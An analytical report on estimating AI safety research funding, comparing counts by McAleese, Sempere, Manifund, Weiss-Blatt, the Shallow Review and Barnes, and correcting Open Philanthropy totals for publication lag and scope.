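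The analyst's best guess was about $1 million a year, or $11 million for 2023 including the NSF programme. To be conservative, the analyst counted only safety research that philanthropists connected to effective altruism weren't already funding, and believed those philanthropists funded most of the best-known academic groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The analyst also left out the benefits of university buildings and degrees, even though philanthropic totals often include training and office space for safety researchers.

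Counting people involves the same choices. More than 200 researchers on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, had listed "AI safety" as an interest when the analyst checked. That count could overstate the amount of academic safety research, because many of them worked at companies or nonprofits, or understate it, because academics in related fields may never have used the label.

### China

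Public information about Chinese safety research consists mostly of paper counts. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, almost 60% more than the roughly 36 it counted in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Each figure covers only one month, and researchers often release papers around conference deadlines, so comparing the same month in two years would be better evidence of growth.

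Concordia identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, co-authored about one in ten of the papers. This suggests that much of the money comes through salaries and general research budgets, as it does for academics elsewhere. More papers could mean more funding, but existing staff may also have switched to safety or started publishing more.

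Statistics on Chinese philanthropy don't list AI safety separately, so they don't show how much it receives. One estimate puts donations to Chinese charities at 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. AI safety's share could be almost nothing. Nick Corvino, who wrote about the subject for the newsletter ChinaTalk, says that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". That is consistent with the small number of independent groups, but EconoTimes notes that the available figures don't show how much those groups receive.

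Chinese law also makes foreign grants harder to follow. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner on temporary projects. In the second case, the money must go through the partner's bank account, so the nonprofit's grants list could name the partner instead of the researchers.

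## How have people estimated funding for the whole field, and do the estimates agree?

Estimates of funding for the whole field usually leave out China and include only rough guesses for companies and universities. People can count the rest by adding up either what organisations spend on safety or what funders give. The earliest of the main estimates used spending, and the later ones mostly use grants.

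### The early counts

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), published by the charity Centre for Effective Altruism, put the field's spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. It counted organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and it included strategy and outreach as well as technical research. Two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent almost all of the 2014 money.

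The author tried to count money when the work happened, not when a funder announced a grant, which took some guesswork. For a set of grants that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded in 2015, the author assumed that researchers spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. The author counted each company researcher as $300,000 of spending, including overheads and computing, and warned that someone who left a nonprofit for OpenAI would count for about ten times as much spending without necessarily doing more research.

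The count's only figure for 2017 is a forecast of $10.5 million, which its author called a very loose guess. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, put the 2019 total at about $40 million. One or two large grants can produce a fourfold increase like this, as a later, more detailed count shows.

### McAleese's overview

In 2023 Stephen McAleese published *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, also the source of the headcount method for companies. McAleese downloaded the public grant databases of Open Philanthropy and other large funders, picked out the AI safety grants and charted them by year. Funding rose by about $13 million a year on average between 2014 and 2024. McAleese defined AI safety as research to reduce risks from advanced AI, which leaves out work on fairness, privacy or jobs.

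McAleese's count includes more than technical research. One of McAleese's examples of an AI safety grant is $250,000 for the Campaign for Responsible AI. The yearly totals also seem to include a large policy grant. A commenter who reworked the smoothing in McAleese's spreadsheet listed $43.2 million for 2017, $4.3 million for 2018 and $63.8 million for 2019. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, lists two grants that probably explain the peaks: $30 million from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in 2017, and $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute, in 2019. Without them, the totals would be about $13 million for 2017 and $9 million for 2019.

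So the 2017 forecast of $10.5 million was roughly right for ordinary grants, even though McAleese's total for that year is four times as high. The $40 million figure for 2019 is harder to check, because a comparison with that year alone wouldn't mean much. McAleese's totals average $37 million a year over 2017–2019 but only $29 million over 2018–2020, so the figure is about the right size.

McAleese updated the overview in January 2025 and put the total for 2024 at $111.2 million. This is the most careful public estimate for that year because it lists every funder's amount separately and mostly relies on grants already made.

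### Manifund's bulletin

The amounts listed by funder in Manifund's 2026 bulletin add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 figures are expected giving, and the bulletin doesn't give either total.

The 2025 column combines database totals, funders' own statements and estimates. It is blank for Astralis, a foundation that funds safety work in Europe and Asia. Astralis gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, possibly much of it in 2025. The table also omits FLI, though its 2025 grants came to only $7.08 million.

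The 2026 column is much less reliable, because many of its figures are targets. The $200 million for Longview Philanthropy comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down, and no live page on its site gives a target for the year. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. Funders may also miss their targets. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that it gave this money, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

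### Databases that combine many funders

Some people have built databases of individual grants so that anyone can calculate their own totals. The EA Grants Database collects records from the larger funders connected to effective altruism. Its developer can update it in seconds by running a script, but it can't be more complete than the lists it copies, and copying adds errors. One user filtered it for Coefficient Giving and found nothing after September, although the funder's own pages listed newer grants. Another noticed that the smallest grants looked like mistakes in reading the data. The developer fixed both problems, but only because users happened to notice them.

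Manifund's *Trace*, launched in August 2026, is much more ambitious. It draws on about two dozen sources, including funders' databases, tax returns, an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website and what recipients say about their own funding. Scripts regularly reread most of these sources. Anyone can submit a correction on the website or email Manifund a list of grants to add, in any format. The code and full dataset are public.

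When a funder doesn't publish its giving, Manifund enters a rough estimate and marks it as one. According to *Announcing Trace*, the team thought a guess was more helpful than nothing. That's reasonable for judging a funder's rough size, but a single estimate for a funder's whole year can't be broken down by research agenda. Even the total for AI safety depends on cause labels that are mostly assigned by AI, and Manifund warns that these may be wrong.

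Trace has no source for companies' spending on their own researchers, and UK AISI is the only government body on its source list. Lightcone Commons was still marked as planned at the end of August. The database also includes many grants for other causes, such as animal welfare, because they were on the funders' lists, but Manifund hasn't tried to make its coverage of those causes complete.

At launch, Trace listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants. By 1 November, less than three months later, it listed $3.5 billion in more than 4,900. The extra $700 million includes old grants and estimates that Manifund added, as well as new grants. The roughly 400 extra records averaged about $1.75 million each, almost three times the average at launch, so a few very large grants or estimates probably account for most of the increase. The earliest year listed also changed from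 2003 to 2007, which suggests that someone corrected or removed some of the oldest records.

### Weiss-Blatt's map

The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years documenting groups that warn about AI, published a map in October 2026 showing $2.879 billion in total funding. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier total of more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor. Critics of AI safety groups have used these totals in political arguments.

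The $2.879 billion total combines past grants, capital transfers, recommendations and projections. A capital transfer moves money to an organisation that will spend it or give it away later. Suppose a donor puts $100 million into a new foundation, which gives away $10 million this year and expects to give another $10 million next year. Adding the transfer, this year's grants and next year's projection gives $120 million, but grant recipients have received only $10 million so far.

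FLI received $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, nearly six times McAleese's total for 2024. McAleese left the donation out of the yearly chart, which is the right choice for a chart of money reaching safety work, but someone studying how much donors have set aside would want to include it.

Weiss-Blatt also sets aside about $868 million as uncertain, equal to 30% of the headline figure. The map covers far more than technical research, including groups that campaign for regulation. Funders therefore can't use it to find out how much technical safety research has received, though it may be a fair picture of the money around a movement. The rise from $1 billion to $2.879 billion doesn't measure growth either, because the newer total includes money that nobody has given yet.

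### Two totals for 2024

Nuño Sempere found McAleese's overview useful but hard to read, and turned it into a table with some extra sources. Sempere's total for 2024 was $189 million, 70% higher than McAleese's. Sempere projected that total from earlier giving, while McAleese's later table relied mainly on grant data for 2024.

| Source of money | Sempere | McAleese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
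| Open Philanthropy | $80M | $63.6M | +$16.4M |
| AI companies' own research | $30M | not included | +$30M |
| Future of Life Institute | $30M | $5M | +$25M |
| UK government taskforce | $20M | not included | +$20M |
| Jaan Tallinn, mainly through SFF | $20M | $13.2M | +$6.8M |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | not included | $9.9M | −$9.9M |
| US National Science Foundation | $5M | $10M | −$5M |
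| AI Safety Fund | not included | $3M | −$3M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $2M | $4M | −$2M |
| Manifund | not included | $1.5M | −$1.5M |
| Smaller donors | $2M | $1M | +$1M |
| Total | $189M | $111.2M | +$77.8M |

Companies and the UK taskforce account for $50 million of the $77.8 million difference because McAleese left both out of the 2024 table, despite having a similar estimate for companies. Sempere didn't know how many years the British government's £100 million would cover, so the taskforce's $20 million for 2024 was a guess.

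Another $25 million of the difference comes from FLI. Sempere assumed that FLI could turn its cryptocurrency into $300 million and would spend it evenly over ten years, or $30 million a year. Even when posting the table, Sempere expected FLI to give far less than that in 2024. FLI's $7.08 million in 2025 suggests the doubt was justified. McAleese's $5 million is also an estimate, based on the grant programmes FLI had announced.

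The smaller differences mostly come from how Sempere and McAleese counted money that Open Philanthropy gave to other funders' programmes. Sempere counted only the part of the Long-Term Future Fund that didn't come from Open Philanthropy. McAleese counted the full budget of the National Science Foundation's programme, including Open Philanthropy's contribution. The government's own share was about $7.5 million a year, halfway between the two estimates' entries for the programme.

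For the four funders that both tables cover with reasonable evidence (Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and the National Science Foundation), Sempere's entries add up to $107 million and McAleese's to $90.8 million. These totals agree fairly well, given that one is a projection and the other a count, but both were probably much too low.

Coefficient Giving later said it had committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, but McAleese's table lists only $63.6 million from it. The $104 million difference is larger than the gap between the two totals. Some of the difference must come from what each figure covers, since the funder filed many fieldbuilding grants outside its AI programme. Grants published late could explain more of it, because McAleese updated the table only weeks after the year ended.

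Some of the money may never have been in the database. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* explains that the database generally left out grants Open Philanthropy advised for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the funds the organization raised or directed that year across all causes. If the same share applied to AI, the database would have left out about $25 million of the $168 million.

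SFF's figures have a similar problem. McAleese found $19.86 million in SFF grants for 2024 and counted $13.2 million of it as AI safety. Manifund reports that SFF's homepage lists a total of $41 million for that year, which may include gifts made outside the main grant rounds. If two thirds of that total went to AI safety, as in McAleese's sample, the amount would be about $27 million. If the share was 86%, as *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found for the following year, it would be about $35 million. Sempere's guess of $20 million is closer to both amounts than McAleese's count.

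Putting the funders' own figures into McAleese's table raises the 2024 total from $111 million to about $230 million. The higher total also counts security and more fieldbuilding, but most people who quote a figure for "AI safety funding" probably want those included.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives a still higher estimate. It puts philanthropy for reducing climate risk at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, which it estimates was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's $168 million, SFF's $41 million and Longview's giving (under about $30 million that year) add up to at most about $239 million. Policy grants and gifts from all other philanthropists would have to add at least about $211 million to reach the lower figure.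 That's possible, but the comparison is weak evidence for a total because it appeared in an appeal to new donors that doesn't list the sums behind it.

### Is there a shortfall in Coefficient Giving's 2025 list?

Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. The 2025 list for its AI fund totals $324.3 million, which is $26.7 million less. Adding the $85.0 million listed for its catastrophic risks fund brings the total to $58.3 million more than the stated commitment. Neither comparison is sound, because the categories don't match.

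The AI fund also pays for policy work, which the $351 million doesn't seem to include, and only part of what Coefficient Giving gives through the other fund is for AI fieldbuilding. An analyst would need to take some money out of the first list and leave some of the second out:

missing grants = $351M − ($324.3M − p) − q = $26.7M + p − q

Here p is the part of the AI fund's list that falls outside the three stated categories, and q is the part of the other fund's list that falls inside them. To find either number, outsiders would have to read all 232 entries, many of which no longer have descriptions.

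The amount missing depends heavily on both. Suppose half of the second fund's list was AI fieldbuilding, so q is $42.5 million. Then almost nothing is missing if only 5% of the AI fund's list was policy, but about $81 million is missing if 30% was. A high policy share is plausible, since *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts $18.4 million for governance in 2023 against $24.6 million for technical safety.

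If p is more than $58.3 million, or 18% of the AI fund's list, some grants must be missing, because even counting the whole second fund wouldn't make up the difference. The missing grants aren't necessarily late or secret. The $351 million may include money from other donors that the funder advised but doesn't list, as in 2024. The two figures may also date some multi-year grants differently.

The two 2025 totals use different definitions, so they don't prove a shortfall. The confirmed grants missing from the 2026 lists are much better evidence of one.

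### Checking a funder's list against a recipient's accounts

Recipients' accounts provide a separate check. An American nonprofit's tax return shows its total contributions for the year, and an analyst can subtract the grants that funders have listed:

unexplained income = contributions on the recipient's return − listed grants to that recipient

A large positive result means that the recipient had donors or grants missing from the lists. The method works best for an organisation with a few big institutional funders, because many small donations would also produce a large positive result. A negative result usually means that the funder and recipient counted a grant in different years, or that a funder recommended a grant it hasn't paid.

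FAR.AI is a good candidate, but the returns on its website stop at 2024, and its largest known grant came in 2025. A rougher check is possible with its own announcement. The known grants from 2025 are the three-year one copied in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, the one from Good Ventures for events and fieldbuilding, and SFF's general support:

$28.675M + $6.65M + $0.919M = $36.2M

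*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* gives the year's commitments only as "over $30 million". This is consistent with the recorded $36.2 million, but an organisation that had raised that much would probably have said "over $35 million". FAR.AI may have left out the events grant. The other two grants total $29.6 million, so the remaining supporters it named would need to give only about $0.4 million to reach $30 million.

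FAR.AI's return for 2025 could settle this, if the analyst reads it carefully. American accounting rules generally require a charity to record an unconditional multi-year promise as income straight away. If the $28.7 million grant was unconditional, the return should therefore show contributions of at least about $36 million, less a small discount for money due later. If the grant had conditions, FAR.AI might record only about a third of it in the first year, and the return would look roughly $19 million too low even with no error or missing payment.

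This method finds missing money for one recipient at a time. Using it on the 20 or 30 largest recipients would give a decent estimate of how much the funders' lists leave out, including grants from donors who publish nothing. Its main weakness is delay, so an analyst who tried it today could learn a lot about 2023 but much less about the years when funding grew fastest.

### Which findings hold up

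Funding has grown quickly by every method, but the estimated rate depends heavily on the sources used. McAleese's figure for 2024 is $111 million, and Manifund's for 2025 is $566 million. Most of that fivefold difference comes from the change of method rather than from a year's growth. For example, McAleese left out Longview, partly because it seemed to get much of its money from Open Philanthropy, but Longview is the second-largest funder for 2025 in Manifund's table.

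A fairer comparison uses the same funders' own figures for both years. Coefficient Giving went from $168 million to $351 million, SFF from $41 million to $35 million, and Longview from about $30 million to $60 million. Their combined total nearly doubled, from about $239 million to $446 million.

The number of funded projects may have grown more slowly than the money. Most of the catastrophic risk grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made were made in 2026. The average entry in its AI fund's list rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in the first ten months of 2026, excluding the $160 million for Resolution.

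Every count of grants also shows the field's dependence on one funder. Open Philanthropy supplied 42% of Sempere's total for 2024, even though that total includes companies and the British government, and 57% of McAleese's. Based on the funders' own figures, its share of the 2024 total is about 72%, the same as Coefficient Giving's share of Manifund's column for 2025. Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54% in Manifund's expected figures for 2026, but it would be 62% without the $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation.

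*A Genealogy of AI Safety* appears to contradict this. It reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and lists $159 million for UK AISI, $74 million for ARIA and smaller sums from Canada, the United States and Australia. But its dataset has only $335 million in grants from all funders for 2024 to mid-2026, while Coefficient Giving alone reported $519 million for 2024 and 2025. The dataset seems to cover large government programmes much better than philanthropic grants, so the finding that governments now give more is probably wrong. The paper is still right that governments have become important funders, which a map of philanthropy alone would miss.

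Safety researchers outside the companies depend heavily on one funder, Coefficient Giving, but the field as a whole doesn't, because companies also fund their own safety research. Anthropic alone may spend as much on it as Coefficient Giving gives.

Scope matters most for technical research, because none of these totals counts it separately. Even for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in 2024, the possible technical total ranges widely. Sorting its grants mostly by title gives $28 million, including about $19 million for evaluations and benchmarks, but Open Philanthropy reported spending roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents alone. If those were all 2024 grants, replacing the $19 million with $25 million raises the technical total to at least $34 million. The upper limit is the full $168 million, if none of it went to fieldbuilding.

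## What happened when people tried to put a figure on each agenda?

Two projects have tried to estimate how much money each kind of technical work received. Gavin Leech and a changing team of co-authors listed funding figures for individual agendas in the first two editions of the Shallow Review. They covered nearly every agenda they had heard of but could fill in fewer than half of the amounts. In October 2024, Thomas Barnes sorted Open Philanthropy's grants by type of research, which produced the $28 million figure for its technical work. Barnes had an amount for every grant but could include only those that Open Philanthropy had already published.

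### Three editions of the Shallow Review

In the 2023 edition, each entry had a line for resources next to an estimate of staff. The list did not distinguish huge companies from people working alone, and Leech suggested that readers could use the money and staff numbers to tell them roughly apart. Very approximate figures are good enough for that.

Most of the 2023 figures were approximate or missing. At least 20 entries had only a question mark, and others had phrases like "many millions" or "some large fraction of the AI industry". The precise figures measured different things. FAR.AI's was a year's income for the whole organisation, OpenAI's was the value of some computing power, and the figures for several people working alone were the size of a single grant. The $5.3 million for all of Redwood Research appeared twice, once under each of its agendas.

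Leech and a co-author had produced that edition unpaid. To pay for the next one, Leech posted a pitch on Manifund. One goal was to help funders quickly see what already had money. Donors could choose a basic update for $8,000 (80 hours of work), a version with much more checking for $13,000, or one that also covered academic research for $17,000. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda contributed towards the basic version. Nanda expected it to contain more errors than a better-funded one, but thought readers would catch most of them in the comments. The project had raised about $10,000 when Open Philanthropy decided to recommend another $5,000 for Arb Research, Leech's company.

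The result was *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). The team spent about an hour on each entry, including the time needed to summarise the agenda and find its researchers, recent papers and critics. They used only public information and warned that this would make them "systematically off by some measure". They replaced the vague resources line with "publicly-announced funding 2023-4", which at least specified a kind of money and a period. They repeated the aim of showing funders what had already received money and how much, but added that "this proves to be hard".

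The change of definition makes the two editions impossible to compare:

| Agenda or organisation | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning (teaching AI systems what people want) | $12,222,246, for one whole research group in 2021 | more than $1,500 |
| QACI, a theoretical proposal for specifying an AI's goals | at least $438,000 | $55,000 |
| FAR.AI | $1,507,686, its income in 2022 | $10,260,827 |
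| Center on Long-Term Risk | £3,375,081, a year's income | $1,327,000 |
| Anthropic | about $100 million | $4 billion, "safety fraction unknown" |

Reward learning's listed funding fell to $1,500 in the 2024 edition because the edition's two-year window excluded an earlier grant. The 2023 figure was for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose five-year grant from Open Philanthropy dates from 2021. Spread evenly over its term, that grant provided $4.4 million for 2023 and 2024. If only a tenth of that went to reward learning, the agenda received almost 300 times the listed amount.

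The 2025 edition has no funding amounts. Its *Methodology* page includes "We don't collate public funding figures" in a list of changes since 2024, but gives no reason. The review still grew, from about 300 links to about 800. The only series of public figures by agenda therefore stops at the end of 2024, before the large increase in funding.

### What the 2024 funding entries contain

The 2024 edition has 57 funding lines:

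| What the line contains | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An amount | 25 | $74,000 for Simplex |
| A rough guess | 4 | "Tens of millions?" for evaluations |
| "N/A" | 24 | OpenAI's work on automating alignment research |
| A question mark | 1 | Mathematical theory of when AI systems would seek power |
| Something else | 3 | "Some fraction" of the money in another entry |

The smallest groups often have the most exact figures. Simplex, a small team that studies what a model must keep track of to predict what comes next, had one listed funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which publishes its recommendations. The reviewers only had to look at one list to find Simplex's $74,000. The three biggest agendas by staff have no funding figure. The review puts evaluations and mechanistic interpretability at more than 100 full-time staff each, and iterative alignment at more than 1,000.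 It describes the funders of evaluations as "basically everyone", so a total would require going through every funder's records and several companies' private accounts.

Some amounts are missing for reasons other than size. The review lists $9,800,854 for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with between 10 and 50 staff, because its three listed funders all announce their grants. Transluce, which builds AI tools for explaining other AI systems, had an estimated six staff but no figure. Its backers were Schmidt Sciences, another organisation and two individuals. AE Studio's alignment team has no figure either, because the consultancy it belongs to pays for it. So an amount in the review mostly means that one organisation did the work and that its donors publish what they give.

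This also means that few of the amounts are for agendas. Nearly every one of the 25 is for a single organisation, team or grant programme. The Center for AI Safety's $9.8 million pays for research, but the centre also helps to design legislation. The review lists the centre under "miscellaneous", along with FAR.AI, Apollo Research and the government safety institutes. Anyone who wants to know how much robustness research received will find only FAR.AI's total for all its work.

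### How far the exact sums can be trusted

Even a precise figure like $74,000 can leave out most of a group's money. The Simplex entry names two researchers. If both worked full-time for the two years, $74,000 would come to $18,500 each per year, which is too little to live on in most places where AI researchers work. They may have started late, worked part-time, or had money that nobody announced.

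The review lists $123,000 in funding and an estimated three full-time staff for Vanessa Kosoy's agenda to build a mathematical theory of aligned agents. It names EA Funds, SFF and a British government agency as funders but omits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which paid about $100,000, half of a two-year stipend for Kosoy. If that payment fell within the review's period, the entry is missing almost half of the agenda's money.

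Sometimes an exact sum covers more than the agenda. Research on causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out the steps that an explanation attributes to it, has $737,000 from Open Philanthropy. According to Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* (2024), that grant covers two years and also pays for course materials and a mentorship programme. A reader had commented that Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures funded the group "at least partially", so there may be other donors and the sum could also be too low.

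The interpretability entry lists $2,642,273 for EleutherAI. The entry for mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags unusual activity inside a model even when nobody can explain it, lists "some fraction" of the same $2,642,273. This is more honest than entering the full sum twice, but it leaves the interpretability entry too high and the anomaly detection entry without a figure. If 30% went to anomaly detection, that agenda received about $793,000 and interpretability received at most $1.85 million. A third agenda, on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, also lists EleutherAI's funders but has no figure, so the money may need to be split three ways.

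Unlike the other 24 amounts, Anthropic's $4 billion came from investors such as Amazon and Google, who were buying a stake in a company that trains and sells AI models. The other amounts add up to about $98 million. Anthropic's entry is about 40 times as large, so the list's total depends largely on what share of Anthropic's money went to safety, which nobody knows. If the share was 1%, Anthropic would add $40 million, and if it was 5%, $200 million. To use the list, a reader would have to leave Anthropic out and remember that the remaining total excludes one of the largest employers of safety researchers.

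The remaining $98 million has smaller problems. The entry for the US National Science Foundation's safety programme gives $18 million and lists Open Philanthropy as the only funder, but Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the programme's $20 million. Anyone using the list to total each funder's giving would credit Open Philanthropy with at least $13 million of public money. In the spreadsheet version, a reader noticed that the Center for AI Safety appeared twice under different names, with mostly the same data, which could inflate the total by another 10%.

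The review's authors had about an hour per entry and told readers what to expect, so none of this makes it careless. The funding lines are good evidence of who funds an agenda, and an amount with a named donor can help a reader find the original grant. But the funding lines can't show which of two agendas received more money unless the gap is enormous and both entries count the same thing.

### Barnes's breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants

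Barnes avoided several of these problems by looking at a single funder. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of the $28 million, and the remaining roughly $9 million went to interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, fieldbuilding and other work.

Barnes then left out evaluations and compared 2024 with the peak year, 2022. To allow for the months still to come, Barnes projected $10.8 million for the whole of 2024, which matches scaling up ten months of grants to twelve. The total for 2022 was $62.1 million:

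fall = 1 − $10.8M / $62.1M = 82.6%

If this was right, the field's largest philanthropic funder had almost stopped paying for technical research other than evaluations. Barnes concluded that very few of the grants directly funded work to make AI systems aligned, controllable or safe by construction.

Two readers objected. Max Nadeau replied that the total was an underestimate because Open Philanthropy had made grants it hadn't yet published. Brian Tan pointed out the fieldbuilding grants in another programme. Both were correct about the facts, but their objections don't establish how much of the fall would remain after a correction.

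### How publication lag affects the trend

Late publication doesn't affect every year equally. When Barnes did the analysis, grants from 2022 had had almost two years or more to appear in the database, and some grants from 2024 had had only a few weeks. Correcting for this requires an estimate of coverage, the share of the money actually given that the record shows, in both years:

true ratio = recorded ratio × (coverage of the earlier year / coverage of the later year)

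The recorded ratio here is $10.8 million divided by $62.1 million, or 0.174. If the record for 2022 was complete, the true fall depends on how much of 2024 was visible:

| Coverage of 2024 | Corrected total for 2024 | Fall since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10.8M | 83% |
| 75% | $14.4M | 77% |
| 50% | $21.6M | 65% |
| 25% | $43.2M | 30% |
| 17.4% | $62.1M | none |

So Barnes's main finding could hold even if Nadeau's objection is true. If Open Philanthropy had disclosed only half of the money, the fall would still be about 65%. More than four fifths of the money would have to be undisclosed for there to be no fall.

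A regular delay in publishing grants would not account for that much. If Open Philanthropy published every grant four months late, the $9 million would be half a year's giving. The full-year total would then be $18 million, which is still a fall of 71%.

### How much was missing?

Funding for evaluations offers one way to estimate coverage. Barnes found about $19 million for evaluations of every kind, 76% of the $25 million that Open Philanthropy later reported for agent benchmarks alone. Two benchmark grants from October 2024 may explain some of the $6 million gap. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists $1.72 million for the University of Maryland to test cybersecurity skills and $829,000 for a German university to test analytical chemistry. If neither grant was public when Barnes counted, the two account for more than 40% of the gap.

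If Open Philanthropy had published its other technical grants at the same rate, they would have come to about $11.8 million for the year, a fall of 81%. But evaluation grants might not be typical, because many of them came from a single call for proposals. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* (2024), for example, records that one grant from that call provided $1,052,500 to test whether AI agents can speed up AI research. Staff may have published these grants in batches, sooner or later than the rest.

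Two copies of the AI grants list from 2025 show the delay more directly. The earlier copy, from Good Ventures' website, lists six grants worth $7.6 million from December 2024 to February 2025, starting with one to Good Ancestors Policy and ending with one to Global Shield. The later copy, from Open Philanthropy's website, lists 13 grants worth $15.4 million between the same two entries, so the earlier copy showed about 49% of the money. The two websites should be comparable, since Open Philanthropy described their databases as almost totally redundant.

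The delay was worse for technical work. The earlier copy had only two technical grants for this period, both to the InterACT Lab at Berkeley and worth a combined $834,400. The later copy adds five more, including two training camps and a project on secure audits of AI systems, bringing the total to $3.9 million. The earlier copy therefore showed only 21% of the technical money, and technical work's share of the list rose from 11% to 25% once the missing grants appeared. With so few grants this could be chance, but it means publication lag can distort the split between kinds of work as well as the total.

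One of the late entries was a $1,557,000 grant to Timaeus. The 2024 Shallow Review lists $700,050 in funding for Timaeus across 2023 and 2024. A funder who read that review early in 2025 and then checked the grants list could have concluded that Timaeus was still very small, when Open Philanthropy had just decided to give it more than twice its funding for the previous two years.

The 21% coverage applies only to the newest three months. If the last three of Barnes's ten months were as badly covered, and the first seven were complete, Barnes counted about 76% of the money. The projected total would rise to about $14 million, and the fall would be 77%.

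The $168 million that Coefficient Giving now reports for 2024 could still support Nadeau's side of the argument. Scaled up to a full year, Barnes's $28 million is about $34 million, only 20% of the $168 million. If the two totals covered the same kinds of grant, and evaluations made up the same share of the missing money, the fall would be just 13%.

But the $168 million also includes security, a lot of fieldbuilding and probably about $25 million from other donors. Without those donors and the agent benchmarks, more than $100 million would remain, and nobody has published how it was split between research, security and fieldbuilding. Open Philanthropy could have spent $62 million of it on research other than evaluations without contradicting any published total.

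### Recounting 2024

Grants from 2024 have now had about two years to appear in the records, so lag should affect the current data much less. Some of the changes in the records raise Barnes's figure, and others lower it.

An early page for Good Ventures' grant to FAR.AI, for alignment projects mentored by Ethan Perez, lists $2.4 million. Good Ventures lowered this to $680,000 in September 2025 without giving a reason. If Barnes counted the original amount, the 2024 total was $1.72 million too high. Recorded amounts can fall, so recent totals can be too high, though people usually worry that they are too low. An analyst who only adds late grants to an old count will miss these reductions.

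Three grants from the last four months of the year may not have been public when Barnes counted. They are the $737,000 from September for causal abstraction, the $885,000 from December for research and fieldbuilding at the University of Texas at Austin, and $709,567 to let some MATS scholars continue their research. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2026) dates the MATS grant to October.

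Tan's objection can also be tested. The main MATS grants and the three FAR.AI grants that Open Philanthropy filed under capacity building total $8.0 million. It also filed $318,272 there for ARENA, which trains engineers for alignment work, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2024)*. Barnes counted fieldbuilding under the AI programme, so it makes sense to count these grants too.

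| Step | 2024 total without evaluations | Fall since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes's count to October | $9.0M | 86% |
| Lower the FAR.AI grant to $680,000 | $7.2M | 88% |
| Add the three later grants | $9.6M | 85% |
| Add the five capacity building items | $17.9M | 71% |

The first row shows a larger fall than Barnes reported because it doesn't add a projection for the rest of the year. The last row understates the fall for Open Philanthropy because it adds capacity building grants to the 2024 figure but not to the 2022 figure.

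Classification matters less than one might expect. Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2024)* records $1.68 million for a group that studies what AI systems can do in order to understand how people might misuse them. An analyst could reasonably count the grant as evaluations or as something else. Moving it into or out of the evaluations category changes the fall by less than three percentage points, because the 2022 total was so large.

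This recount corrects Barnes's total for a handful of known grants but doesn't re-sort the whole year. Finding smaller grants that appeared late would require reading every 2024 entry. Those grants would have to add up to more than $44 million to return the total to its 2022 level, and that much money would be hard to overlook in a database two years later.

Barnes's finding about evaluations held up well. If agent benchmarks alone received $25 million and all other technical work received $9.6 million, evaluations took at least 72% of the money. Counting the capacity building grants lowers this to 58%, still a majority. A single call for proposals produced many of these grants, so we can't conclude that Open Philanthropy had come to prefer evaluations permanently.

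The fall in funding for other research also seems real for the grants in the public database, though it was probably around 70% or 80% rather than exactly 82.6%. It is less certain for all the money Open Philanthropy directed, which includes other donors' grants.

Comparing 2024 with the peak year also makes the fall look larger than comparing it with an average year would. Redwood Research's 18-month grant from 2022, at $10.7 million, was about as large as Barnes's entire projection for 2024. If Redwood's next big grant arrived in January rather than December, a yearly total could change by more than all the corrections for late publication.

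The low point didn't last, either. FAR.AI's $28.7 million and Redwood's $36 million, both from late 2025, together exceed everything Barnes counted for 2022 outside evaluations, although FAR.AI will spend some of its money on events and fellowships. A donor who read Barnes's analysis in 2026 and gave to AI control because Open Philanthropy had abandoned it would have been responding to a shortage that was already a year out of date.

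## How can a funder find real gaps when the record is incomplete?

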